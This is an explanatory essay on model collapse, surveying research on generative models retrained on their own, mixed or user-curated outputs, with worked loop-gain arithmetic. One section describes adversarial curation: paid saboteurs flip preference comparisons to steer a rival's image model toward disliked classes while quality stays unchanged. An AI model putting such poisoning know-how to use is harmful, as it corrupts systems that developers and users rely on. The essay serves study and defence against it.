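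This is the retraining equation with a gain above 1. Let x be the logarithm of the odds of A against B. Each round multiplies x by 1/T, which here is 1.25, and there is no outside contribution. At a temperature of 1.25 the gain would be 0.8, and the two wordings would return to equal shares. Marchi and colleagues proved a broader result for a pool of data that keeps its old contents. Without enough outside data, any temperature other than 1 eventually leads either to a small set of outputs or to equal probabilities over a large set. (Real language models apply temperature to one token at a time, so the odds of whole sentences change less neatly than in the example.)

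Developers also truncate, allowing only the most likely tokens. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) points out that low temperature and tight truncation both remove rare outputs from the text that trains the next model. For a bell curve, keeping only the central 95% of samples cuts the variance by 24% per round, even with infinite data. After ten rounds, 6% of the variance is left, whereas sampling noise alone, with 100 samples per round, would typically leave 90%.

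The gain depends on what x measures. If x is the variance, the truncated bell curve has a gain of 0.76 and x settles at zero. If x is the log odds of a central value against a fixed tail value, the gain is 1/0.76, or about 1.3, and x grows without limit. The second measure is the one that matches the idea of common outputs crowding out rare ones.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues compared biased and unbiased sampling in image models in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024). They trained one type of model on photographs of faces and another on handwritten digits, then trained each successor from scratch on generated images only. A setting called λ controlled the bias. With λ at 1, sampling was unbiased and drew on everything the model had learned. Lower values kept samples closer to the model's most typical images.

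Without the bias (λ = 1), both quality and variety declined, and the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. With λ at 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, quality held steady or improved, but variety fell faster than without the bias. In another run, with λ at 0.8, the digits stayed legible, but by the tenth generation the model produced little more than one version of each digit. A developer who inspected the images one by one might have preferred this model to the unbiased one.

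The unbiased face models also developed a cross-hatched pattern, which became more visible with each generation. Alemohammad and colleagues call this progressive amplification, but a gain of 1 is enough to produce it. If the network adds the same faint pattern every round, the pattern then builds up by equal steps. Something similar may have happened in an X-ray image generator that He and colleagues trained on its own output. The share of male patients in its images rose from 53% to 70% in four rounds of 5,534 images. Random sampling would typically have moved it by little more than one percentage point, so either the generator or the method for estimating sex from the increasingly poor images must have had a systematic error.

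### Does collapse spiral?

Descriptions of model collapse often suggest a self-reinforcing spiral. Marchi and colleagues warned of a possible "spiraling decay" of models and the internet, and Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, write that models "reinforce their own errors". Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* describes only small errors adding up until the output is gibberish. Errors can add up at a gain of 1, but a self-reinforcing spiral needs a gain above 1. If biased sampling supplies the extra gain, removing the bias should remove most of the narrowing.

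Drayson and colleagues ran that comparison on wikitext2, retraining models for nine rounds with six methods of choosing tokens. The results below are for one of those models, SmolLM2 (360 million parameters), with five of the methods. The diversity score falls when a text repeats itself, and human text scores 89.

| How SmolLM2 chose tokens | Perplexity, first model and after nine rounds | Diversity, first model and after nine rounds |
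|---|---|---|
| Beam search (looks for the likeliest sequence) | 13.4, 88.9 | 6.8, 2.9 |
| Temperature of 0.9 | 13.4, 23.7 | 83.0, 24.4 |
| Likeliest tokens that make up 95% of the probability | 13.4, 21.8 | 87.4, 47.4 |
| 50 likeliest tokens | 13.4, 19.0 | 82.6, 57.4 |
| Unbiased sampling | 13.4, 14.8 | 90.8, 91.6 |

With unbiased sampling, SmolLM2 barely changed. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 removed most of the diversity in its output. For this model, the reinforcing part of the loop came almost entirely from the sampling method.

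Shumailov and colleagues generated the Wikipedia text in their *Nature* experiment with beam search, although Alemohammad and colleagues described a 2023 version of that work as free of sampling bias. Beam search left SmolLM2 with about six times the perplexity that unbiased sampling did. The bell-curve theorem in the *Nature* paper is about noise, but the paper's language model, OPT-125m, was also pushed strongly towards likely text. Without an unbiased run of OPT-125m, nobody can say how much each effect contributed, but I expect beam search mattered far more over nine rounds.

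The clinical study by He and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had GPT-2 write X-ray reports at a temperature of 0.7, with truncation. In one test they raised the number of generated reports from 5,000 per round to 25,000 by the fourth round, which should have slowed any loss caused by small samples. The final vocabulary was still only 84 words, compared with 62 without the increase, and the model's perplexity on real reports was worse. Chance also cannot explain the loss of words in the larger experiment, where about 200 survived. By the formula from Suresh and colleagues, a word that occurs 20 times has a better than 99% chance of lasting four rounds, and far more than 200 words must occur that often in 216,307 reports.

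Unbiased sampling isn't always safe. In the wikitext2 runs by Drayson and colleagues, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29 to 59 under unbiased sampling, and its text lost nearly all statistical resemblance to human writing. But its diversity score rose to 99.8, well above the human level, so its text had become incoherent without becoming less varied. This is probably because a weak model gives a little probability to a great deal of nonsense. Unbiased sampling puts some of that nonsense into the next training set, while truncation would have filtered most of it out. SmolLM2, which is about three times as large and several years newer, probably produced fewer such errors.

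## The same training with human data kept or added

Most of the models in those experiments learned from their predecessor's latest output, because the researchers discarded the older text before each new round. A developer could instead keep the old text, or collect new human text every time. Discussions of model collapse often lump these together as "mixing in real data", but they affect the loop in different ways:

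- **Replacing:** each model's output takes the place of all earlier text.
- **Accumulating:** each model's output joins a pool that also keeps the original human text and everything generated since, but no new human text arrives.
- **Adding fresh data:** new human text arrives every round, whether or not the developer keeps the old text.

The loop is reinforcing under all of these arrangements, so the naive prediction is always runaway.

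### Replacing against accumulating

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing with accumulating. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories containing 470 million tokens. In each round, the current model wrote a new collection of the same size. A newly initialised model then made one pass through either the new collection alone or the whole pool. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so even the "real" data here was synthetic. It still counts as outside data, because its content did not depend on the models in the loop.)

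The table gives the perplexity of the smallest model, a version of GPT-2 with 9 million parameters, on the original stories. The paper reports losses, so the perplexities here are the exponentials of those losses.

| Training text for the next model | Temperature | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 1 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Latest output only, in growing amounts | 1 | 6.2 | 8.8 | not reported |
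| Everything so far | 1 | 6.2 | 5.7 | not reported |
| Latest output only | 0.3 | 6.2 | 337 | about 19,000 |
| Everything so far | 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | not reported |

Under accumulation, each later model trained on more text than the first, which could have explained accumulation's advantage. In the second row, which controls for this, the latest model generated as much text as the accumulated pool would have held, and its successors still got worse, though more slowly. Llama 2 models with 12 million to 126 million parameters showed the same contrast between replacing and accumulating data. The slight improvement under accumulation probably reflects longer training, since the first model had trained on its stories only once.

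Accumulation worked less well for images. The team trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of celebrities. With replacement, the generator ended up producing a single kind of face. With accumulation, its error rose much more slowly, but glasses and accessories became rare in its output. The model could still reproduce glasses accurately when given a photograph that contained them, even though they rarely appeared in the new faces it generated.

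### Why a growing pool limits the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference with linear regression, in which each model predicts an output as a weighted sum of inputs. The first model fits real measurements. It then generates outputs for the same inputs, with random noise added, and the next model fits those. Earlier work had shown that, with replacement, the expected squared error in round n is n times the first model's. With accumulation, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that it is the first model's error multiplied by

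1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. If the developer replaces the data but generates more of it each round, the multiplier is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows without limit, though very slowly.

| Round | Latest data only | Latest data only, in growing amounts | Everything so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
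| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.64 |

*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that later work claims the π²/6 limit for all models.

When data accumulates, the loop gain is still exactly 1, and any error in the first batch stays in full. Accumulation is not a balancing loop, because the original data doesn't pull each new model back towards the truth. Suppose 3% too many of the stories in a pool have happy endings. A model that learns the pool exactly writes new stories with the same excess, so adding them to the pool leaves the excess at 3%.

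Keeping the earlier batches reduces the effect of noise. The tenth batch is a tenth of the pool, so a random error in it moves the pool's average a tenth as much as it would under replacement. Its contribution to the squared error is a hundredth as large, which is why the formula contains squares. The policing urn settled for the same reason when crime rates were equal.

A consistent bias in how a model samples is harder to control than noise. Suppose every model exaggerates any deviation in its training data by a quarter, so the loop gain under replacement is 1.25. The first model's deviation then grows about 7.5-fold by the tenth model. In an accumulating pool, it grows only 1.6-fold by the tenth model and about fivefold by the thousandth, but it never stops growing. This agrees with Marchi and colleagues' proof about low temperatures in a pool that keeps its contents. The good result at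 a temperature of 0.3 after four rounds therefore doesn't show what would happen after four hundred. The slow rise in the image generator's error is also ambiguous, because the error could keep growing or eventually level off.

### The pull of fresh human text

Fresh human text does pull the model back. Hardt analysed a language model that learns its training data perfectly from unlimited text. If a share f of each round's data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, then

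deviation(next) = (1 − f) × deviation

The deviation is the gap between the model's probability for a word in a given context and how often people use that word there. The loop gain is the machine-written share of the data. With 10% fresh human text, the gain is 0.9, so 35% of the initial deviation remains after ten rounds.

The same formula applies to words the model has lost, which never return if it trains only on its own output. With 10% fresh human text, a lost word returns to 10% of its human frequency after one round, 19% after two and 65% after ten.

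Keeping all the old text slows this recovery. If every round adds the same amounts to the pool and 10% of each addition is fresh human text, Hardt's formula makes the deviation fall roughly as t to the power −0.1, where t is the number of rounds. Halving it then takes about 1,000 times as many rounds, because 2 to the power 10 is 1,024. The table assumes an initial pool as large as one round's additions:

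| Rounds | Deviation left, old text discarded | Deviation left, old text kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 66% |
| 1,000 | effectively none | 52% |

A large stock of training data changes slowly, so it protects the model from the random errors of any one round but also preserves old mistakes. Hardt's calculation assumes unlimited data, which has no sampling noise, so it includes only the preservation of old mistakes. A developer worried about noise has a reason to keep the old data, but a systematic fault in part of it is a reason to remove that part.

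According to Hardt's result, published in July 2026, no minimum share of fresh human text is needed to eliminate the deviation. The share can shrink towards zero, provided that the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit. Suppose the developer discards old text and the fresh shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The fraction of the initial deviation left after each round is then also 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which shrinks to zero. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and half of the initial deviation never disappears.

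When the developer keeps the old text, whether the model converges depends on the sum over all rounds of new human text as a share of the whole pool. If people and machines each write a constant amount per round, this share falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the round number, and the model still converges. It might not if machine output keeps growing. Suppose the pool starts with one unit of text and people add one unit per round, while models add one unit in the first round, two in the second and three in the third. The pool then grows as the square of the number of rounds, so human text arrives too slowly to correct it fully, and a third of the initial deviation never goes away.

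### Reusing the same human data

Many developers have a fixed set of human data which they can use again in every round. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied this case. They kept all the real data, replaced the generated data each round, and continued training from the previous model's weights. If λ is the number of generated examples per real one, they proved that retraining returns to the best available model whenever it starts close enough to it and

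λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the real data and the best model of the chosen type. α is the curvature of the training objective around that model, and L is how quickly the curvature can vary from one example to another. If the model type can represent the data perfectly, ε is zero, and the condition requires more than two real examples per generated one. If Lε/α is 0.5, it requires more than three.

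The condition guarantees stability, but a model that breaks it can still be stable. For a perfect model type, the gain in Hardt's formula equals the generated share of the data, λ/(1 + λ), which is below 1 for any finite λ. Bertrand and colleagues also assumed unlimited data in this theorem. With a finite sample, they guarantee only that the model stays near the best one. Reused data can pull a model back only towards that particular sample, including its accidental gaps, while fresh data does not have this limit.

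The experiments used diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, retraining stayed stable even with one generated image per real image. On 70,000 photographs of faces, it stayed stable only when λ was below about 0.5. Training on generated images alone made every model diverge. Even when retraining was stable, the stronger diffusion model's images became less faithful over the rounds, while their variety increased.

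In *Position*, a paper on how researchers use the term "model collapse", Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) objected that starting each model from the previous one's weights helps keep successive models close together, and that they knew of no frontier model pretrained this way. This makes Bertrand and colleagues' theorem a weaker guide to pretraining, though fine-tuning often does start from an existing model.

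### When every round adds the same error

Hardt's convergence to human frequencies depends on each model learning its data exactly. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, let the model make an error of its own in every round. People label m new examples and the latest model labels k, all of which join the training pool. If a model's bias exceeds that of its training data by at most δ, Taori and Hashimoto proved that its bias relative to human labels never exceeds

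δ × (m + k)/m

A short calculation explains this. Suppose each model adds one percentage point of bias to whatever its training pool already contains, and each round people label 1,000 examples without bias while the model labels 9,000. The pool's bias, D, stops changing when each new batch has the same bias. The model's nine tenths of the batch has a bias of D + 1 and the rest has none, so D = 0.9 × (D + 1), which gives D = 9. A model trained on this pool therefore has a bias of 10 points.

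This is the retraining equation with a gain of 0.9 and a constant push of 1, which settles at 10. Keeping old data slows the approach to that limit but doesn't change it. With ten per cent human data, an old error eventually disappears, but an error that recurs in every round builds up to ten times the amount added each round.

Taori and Hashimoto illustrate the recurring error with photographs of healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, that do not reveal the person's profession. A classifier that always chooses the most likely label calls everyone a nurse. If its labels make up half of the next dataset, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that labels a random two thirds of the images "nurse" keeps the proportions unchanged but gets more labels wrong. Taori and Hashimoto call a learning method "uniformly faithful" if its models' outputs have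 nearly the same bias as their training data, whatever labels that data contains.

Two of their experiments used the same amounts of data but produced very different errors. Both started with 50,000 labelled images and added 5,000 per round, and the latest model labelled either 80% or 50% of each addition. In one experiment, half of the images showed dogs. After about 90 rounds, the share of images that the classifier called dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the additions and by 0.3 points when it labelled 50%. The classifier's accuracy still improved, because the dataset had grown tenfold.

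In the other experiment, models identified activities and the people doing them. For activities that already had a female skew, 70% of the human labels were female, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. Multiplying this 20-point error by five for the 80% condition, or by two for the 50% condition, puts the theoretical limit above 100%. After 16 rounds, the models predicted "female" 97% and 95% of the time, respectively. Activities with a male skew became more male in the same way. The machine share of new labels was the same in both experiments, so the results differed mainly because of how closely the first models reproduced their data.

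In the third experiment, Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences, starting from 20,000 human examples and adding 1,000 human and 4,000 generated ones per round. They counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. Human completions contained 0.1 on average. The average for generated completions rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling, which draws from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

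The beam-search result exceeded the bound, which allows the initial excess to grow, but not to double, within a dozen rounds. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, and nothing guarantees that a beam-search model will stay equally faithful when its training data changes. Toxic completions fell instead, from 14.5% with the first beam-search model to 11.5% with the final one, against 23% in the human data. This loop was also reinforcing because it widened the initial shortfall, though anyone watching only toxicity would have welcomed the change.

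A model can be faithful without random sampling. A classifier that fits every example in its training set often reproduces the proportions of the labels even when it always picks the most likely one. Other researchers had named this pattern distributional generalisation. A plausible reason is that the classifier has memorised individual images of doctors as well as nurses, and new images resemble some of each. Taori and Hashimoto used this to repair the beam-search loop by deliberately overfitting GPT-2, with five times as many training steps. The final average fell from 5.7 quotation marks to 0.8, but the text became less coherent and the share of memorised output rose from 11% to 25%.

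### Small amounts of synthetic data that did damage

Two studies seem to contradict the idea that a little human data is enough. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, warned that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. In their simplest case, again linear regression, the error on real data is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

The first term is ordinary estimation error. It depends on the noise σ², the number of inputs d and the number of examples n, and it shrinks as n grows. In the second term, p is the synthetic share of the data and c² measures how much the synthetic source differs from the real one. Adding data doesn't reduce this term unless the synthetic share also falls.

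With σ² and c² both equal to 1, a synthetic share of 1% sets a floor of 0.0001, which equals the estimation error at 10,000 examples per input. A share of 10% raises the floor to 0.01, which equals the estimation error at only 100 examples per input. So the damage matters most to developers who have huge datasets and want the lowest possible error. By the paper's more exact formula, synthetic data can help when real data is scarce. With 100 inputs, 1,000 real examples and a c² of 0.1, adding 1,000 synthetic examples lowers the error from 0.11 to 0.08.

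This main result concerns a single round of training on a fixed synthetic source. A source that is off by c produces a model that is off by p × c. If that model became the next source, p would be the loop gain, and at 1% synthetic data each round would remove 99% of the remaining deviation. The floor persists only if something keeps supplying the same error, as the biased classifiers in Taori and Hashimoto's experiments did.

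Dohmatob and colleagues also mixed generated stories into the training data of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Moderate amounts of these stories slowed the model's improvement as the dataset grew. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the language experiment did not run far enough to establish that. Simple networks trained to recognise handwritten digits did stop improving.

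*Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse* (Bohacek and Farid, 2023) reports results that are harder to reconcile with the theory. Bohacek and Farid fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 900 photographs of faces, 30 from each of 30 demographic groups. In each of five rounds, the latest model generated new faces, which made up 3.3%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the next training set. At every percentage, the model ended up producing badly distorted faces. A control model fine-tuned only on real photographs for five rounds showed no distortion, so repeated fine-tuning alone did not cause it.

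At 3.3%, only 30 of the 900 images came from the model. Under Hardt's formula, the gain would be 0.033 and any deviation would vanish almost at once. But the formula assumes that data influences a model in proportion to its share and that the model learns only from that data. Fine-tuning a large network on 900 images may violate both assumptions, and some of the damage carries over through the old weights rather than through the images.

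Bohacek and Farid tested two simpler explanations, using fully generated training sets. Matching the colours of generated images to real ones did not help, nor did removing visibly poor images in every round. The distortions also spread to prompts unrelated to the training faces, such as a football team grilling hamburgers at a ski resort. Bohacek and Farid did not identify the cause. Bertrand and colleagues also fine-tuned diffusion models on faces, with far more generated images per real one, yet some of their runs remained stable. They used 70,000 real images, compared with Bohacek and Farid's 900, which may well be the important difference, but neither group varied the dataset size to test this.

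Bohacek and Farid then trained the model from the 25% mixture for five more rounds on real photographs only. Its average realism score returned to the original level, although some faces kept their artefacts. Fresh data therefore partly restored this model too. This partial recovery fits poorly with the review by Xie and Hu, which describes collapse as generally irreversible and recovery as nearly impossible.

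### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Under three of them, collapse means that a model's average error on real data rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Under four others, it means that the variety of the output shrinks towards nothing, that whole categories disappear or merge, that rare cases vanish, or that the model produces things unlike any real data. Under the last, a model has collapsed if extra training data no longer improves it at the expected rate.

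In an image experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues kept the real faces in the training data and accumulated generated ones. The model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They considered this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising. Both descriptions fit a reinforcing loop that has settled at a higher error than it started with.

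The definitions also separate the studies that seemed to conflict over small amounts of synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues showed that a fixed flaw limits the value of more data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that random errors in an accumulating pool need not add up to an unlimited total. Both can be true of the same model. Bohacek and Farid's distorted faces, however, are bad by almost any definition.

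Schaeffer and colleagues argue that replacement is a poor model of what AI companies do, because existing internet data remains available after a model is trained and the leading companies have already stored large amounts of human text. They expect average error to rise neither catastrophically nor without limit. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both this position paper and the accumulation study, so the paper is not an independent assessment of that study. A more realistic arrangement may be a growing pool of data from which each model trains on only a sample. Error appeared to stabilise in experiments with this arrangement, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof that it must.

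They do expect models to lose rare kinds of data, at a rate still unknown, and they point out that the harm may fall mostly on small groups of people. The accumulation theorems offer little protection against this loss, because they limit average error and a rare case contributes almost nothing to an average. Most of the glasses had already disappeared from the celebrity faces while the accumulating model's error was rising only slowly.

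## Images and text selected by users

Most of the experiments with human data fed a model's outputs into the next training set without choosing among them. People who share generated images and text do choose. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four images for each prompt, and the user enlarges a favourite. JourneyDB, a dataset of Midjourney images, contains only images that users enlarged in this way. Researchers call such selection curation. (Chatbot companies collect a similar signal through thumbs-up buttons.)

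If users like a certain kind of image, they select it disproportionately often, and it fills more of the next training set. The next model then produces it more often, which gives users more chances to select it. The loop has no negative links, so the naive prediction is again runaway drift, with that kind of image crowding out everything else. Users favour the same kind of image every round, so this time the prediction doesn't depend on small samples or a biased sampling method.

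### How selection multiplies a share

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the rule. Every output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much users like it. A user who sees K outputs picks each one with a probability proportional to its weight, e^r(x). If K is large and the next model learns the selected outputs perfectly, then

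new share = old share × weight / average weight

The average covers everything the current model produces, so an output gains ground only if its weight is above the model's average.

Suppose users favour one type of image 1.5 to 1 over everything else, and it starts with a 10% share. The average weight is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.05, so after one round the share is 0.1 × 1.5/1.05, or 14.3%. The last column of the table shows the type's share when half of each round's data is real and the type always makes up 10% of that real data.

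| Round | Share, selected images only | Share, half real images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 12% |
| 3 | 27% | 15% |
| 5 | 46% | 16% |
| 10 | 87% | 16% |
| 17 | 99% | 16% |

When the model is retrained only on images that users selected, the favoured type reaches half of all outputs in about five rounds and 99% in 17. Each round multiplies the odds of that type relative to the rest by 1.5, much as unequal crime rates skewed the urn model of policing.

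While the favourite type is very rare, each pass through the loop multiplies a small addition to its share by about 1.5, which is the loop gain. The gain falls as the type spreads, because it increasingly competes with itself, and drops below 1 at a share of about 45%. Since the share cannot exceed 100%, the runaway ends with the outputs narrowed to this one type.

A low sampling temperature also has a gain above 1, but it strengthens whichever output is already most common, while curation can make a rare output the most common if users like it.

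The process is slower when users choose from fewer candidates. A type of image that users always prefer can at most double its share each round when they choose between two candidates, and at most quadruple it when they choose among four. With two candidates, the type in the example needs about 12 rounds to reach half of all outputs and 33 to reach 99%.

### What repeated selection maximises

Ferbach and colleagues proved that with selected data only, each round raises the average weight by at least

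(K − 1)/K × variance of the weights / largest weight

The average weight stops rising only when the variance is zero, meaning users like all the remaining outputs equally. The process provably always reaches this point, where the average equals the largest weight available. In this sense, repeated curation maximises the users' reward by using up the variety that selection works on.

The largest weight available is that of the best output the first model could already produce, since selection only changes the proportions of existing outputs. And the variance that vanishes is the variance in reward. If users like landscapes and portraits equally and prefer both to everything else, both survive in their original ratio. (With finite samples, chance would eventually remove one of them.)

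The rule also connects curation to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. RLHF raises a model's reward while penalising movement away from the original model. With many candidates per choice, t rounds of curation have the same result as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t. The equivalent penalty is therefore a tenth as strong after ten rounds as after one, although nobody has chosen to weaken it.

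Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a classifier in place of the user. When the classifier rewarded images that looked like airplanes, the model produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its label, whichever class it assigned. The proportions of the ten classes still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier recognised some classes more easily than others. A developer who filters images for clarity could change what they depict in the same way.

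### Selected images mixed with real ones

In the worked example, real data holds the favoured type at 16%, which is still above its real frequency of 10%. In Hardt's analysis of unselected text, any constant share of fresh human data eventually removed the whole deviation. Curation adds a new push every round, so the model settles where that push balances the pull of the real data:

| Real share of each round's data | Where the favoured type settles |
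|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
| 33% | 28% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 1% | 97% |

A rare type's gain is now 1.5 times the machine-made share of the data. It exceeds 1 once more than two thirds of the images are machine-made, and around that point the settled share starts to climb steeply. With ten per cent real data, nearly three quarters of this loop's output ends up being a single type.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if there are fewer than 1/(K − 1) selected images per real one. With four candidates (K = 4), that means more than three real images for each selected one. With five real images for each selected one, no kind of image can exceed 2.5 times its share of the real data, by the same reasoning. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the worked example settles without meeting it. In a CIFAR-10 run with two real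 images per selected one, the ten classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

### Users who disagree, and users who cheat

The rule so far assumes that all users have the same taste. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) extends it to two groups. For each group, the extended rule multiplies an output's share by the weight that group gives it, then divides by the group's average weight. The new share combines the two results in proportion to the groups' sizes. Wei and Zhang meant one group to represent saboteurs, but the formula applies to any two groups.

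Suppose 55% of users favour photographs over drawings by 1.5 to 1 and 45% favour drawings equally strongly. By this rule, the model slowly settles at 75% photographs and 25% drawings. As drawings become rare, their fans select them at up to 1.5 times their share. This balancing effect preserves some variety, but if fans of drawings make up 40% of users or fewer, it is too weak and drawings disappear. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, a 2025 analysis of users with differing tastes, treats reference data as a regulariser, similar in role to Hardt's penalty on large predictions.

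Wei and Zhang consider a company that pays saboteurs to make bad selections on a rival's platform. They proved that the genuine users' reward still rises to its maximum if the saboteurs' weights are positively correlated with the users' own, but this guarantee does not hold if the correlation is negative. In the earlier example of a type favoured 1.5 to 1, if saboteurs make a fifth of all selections and always pick something else, the type settles at 40% instead of taking over. If they make a third, it disappears.

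In a CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users liked airplanes most of the ten image classes. Attackers flipped 20% of the comparisons between images. When they flipped comparisons at random, the model still produced many airplanes and cars, though results varied a good deal between runs. When they chose the comparisons for maximum effect, the model produced mostly the classes users liked least, such as horses and ships. Image quality hardly changed, so a developer who checked only for visible damage could miss the attack. Adding real data pulled the model towards the mixture of classes in that data, but not towards what users wanted.

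Even without deliberate sabotage, more curation can make a model suit its users less well when several models train on one another's outputs, as Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) show in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*.

### Preferences that follow the model

If users' preferences are fixed, the starting share of the type of output they prefer affects only how long that type takes to dominate. A type favoured 1.5 to 1 needs 17 rounds to reach 99% if it starts at 10%, and 23 if it starts at 1%. If people come to like what they see most often, the starting share can also affect which type dominates.

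*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this second loop. After each retraining, users' preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs. Users' selections influence the model, whose outputs then influence users' preferences, and both influences are reinforcing.

Without reference data, the model and its users can settle into a state where the model produces any one output exclusively and users prefer exactly that output. A model with a thousand possible outputs has at least a thousand such end states, and the starting point determines which one it reaches. Wei and colleagues say that even a slight advantage eventually decides the outcome, but their convergence theorem applies only when one output already dominates and users' preferences are already close to it. If the outputs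 have unrelated features, the theorem requires the winner to start with more than 87.5% of the total.

In one set of experiments, an image model trained on CIFAR-10 generated 10,000 images per round, a simulated user selected 5,000 of them, and the model then trained on those. When the user initially preferred airplanes, their share rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the user initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead.

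According to the formula, this should have happened much faster. The simulated user was about 148 times as likely to pick a clear airplane as a clear image of anything else, which would raise the share of airplanes from 10% to 94% in one round. The actual loop was probably slower because the first 10,000 images included only about 1,000 airplanes and each round of fine-tuning was short.

These runs also provide little evidence about changing tastes. With β at 0.01, preferences moved only about 18% of the way towards the model's output in 20 rounds, so most of the narrowing came from a nearly fixed preference. In a run with β at 0.3, the user's taste at first spread across all ten classes, following the model's varied output. The model still came to concentrate on airplanes, but more slowly.

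Wei and colleagues proved that with enough reference data in every round, the model and its users converge to the same stable state from any starting point. When 90% of the training images were real, the class shares stayed nearly equal whether the user initially preferred airplanes or cats. When half were real, the airplane share settled at around 50%.

The theorem does not cover those experiments, because at the preference strength they used, its condition allows only about one machine-made image in ten billion. Wei and colleagues note that this is a worst-case bound and that larger shares can work in practice. The evidence for realistic mixtures is therefore experimental and covers only 20 rounds. Wei and colleagues report that tests with GPT-2 on AG News, a collection of news texts in four categories, also supported their theory.

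Reference data does not have to resemble the real world. In one test, the goal was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% of output each, although the user preferred airplanes. The most efficient mixture that met the goal was one third reference images, and each of the four classes made up 24.3% of those images. A third of 24.3% is about 8%, so this mixture would meet the goal even if the user never selected a frog. After 20 rounds, all four classes were above 8%. An evenly balanced reference set did not achieve this even when it supplied half of the training data.

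### The lock-in hypothesis

The same pair of loops could act on beliefs. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. Neither the people nor the models account for their influence on the other, so both count the same evidence repeatedly. The paper defines lock-in as a state in which one set of beliefs is dominant and persistent and the alternatives have faded.

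Their mathematical version has one AI and N − 1 users, all estimating an unknown number. In every round each of them takes a noisy measurement and combines it with what they hear. The AI gives each user's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. Qiu and colleagues proved that everyone converges on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

and that above this threshold the probability of converging on the truth is zero. The product is a loop gain: it measures how much confidence comes back after a trip from the users to the AI and back again. With 100 users, weights of 0.1 in each direction put it at exactly 1. Adding users doesn't necessarily raise it, because people tend to trust each member of a large crowd less.

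Above the threshold, confidence in the earliest measurements grows exponentially as it circulates. New measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so they never catch up. But the theorem does not show that the final belief is far from the truth. The early evidence from 100 users already averages many independent measurements, so its error may be small. Larger dangers are that the group becomes certain of its answer, or that all its members began with the same mistake.

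In a simulation, 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court earlier, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Pure averaging would have left it near 0.5, so the language model itself must have caused some of the shift. The simulated people also had no new evidence and were told how much to trust the authority, so the result is weak evidence about human users.

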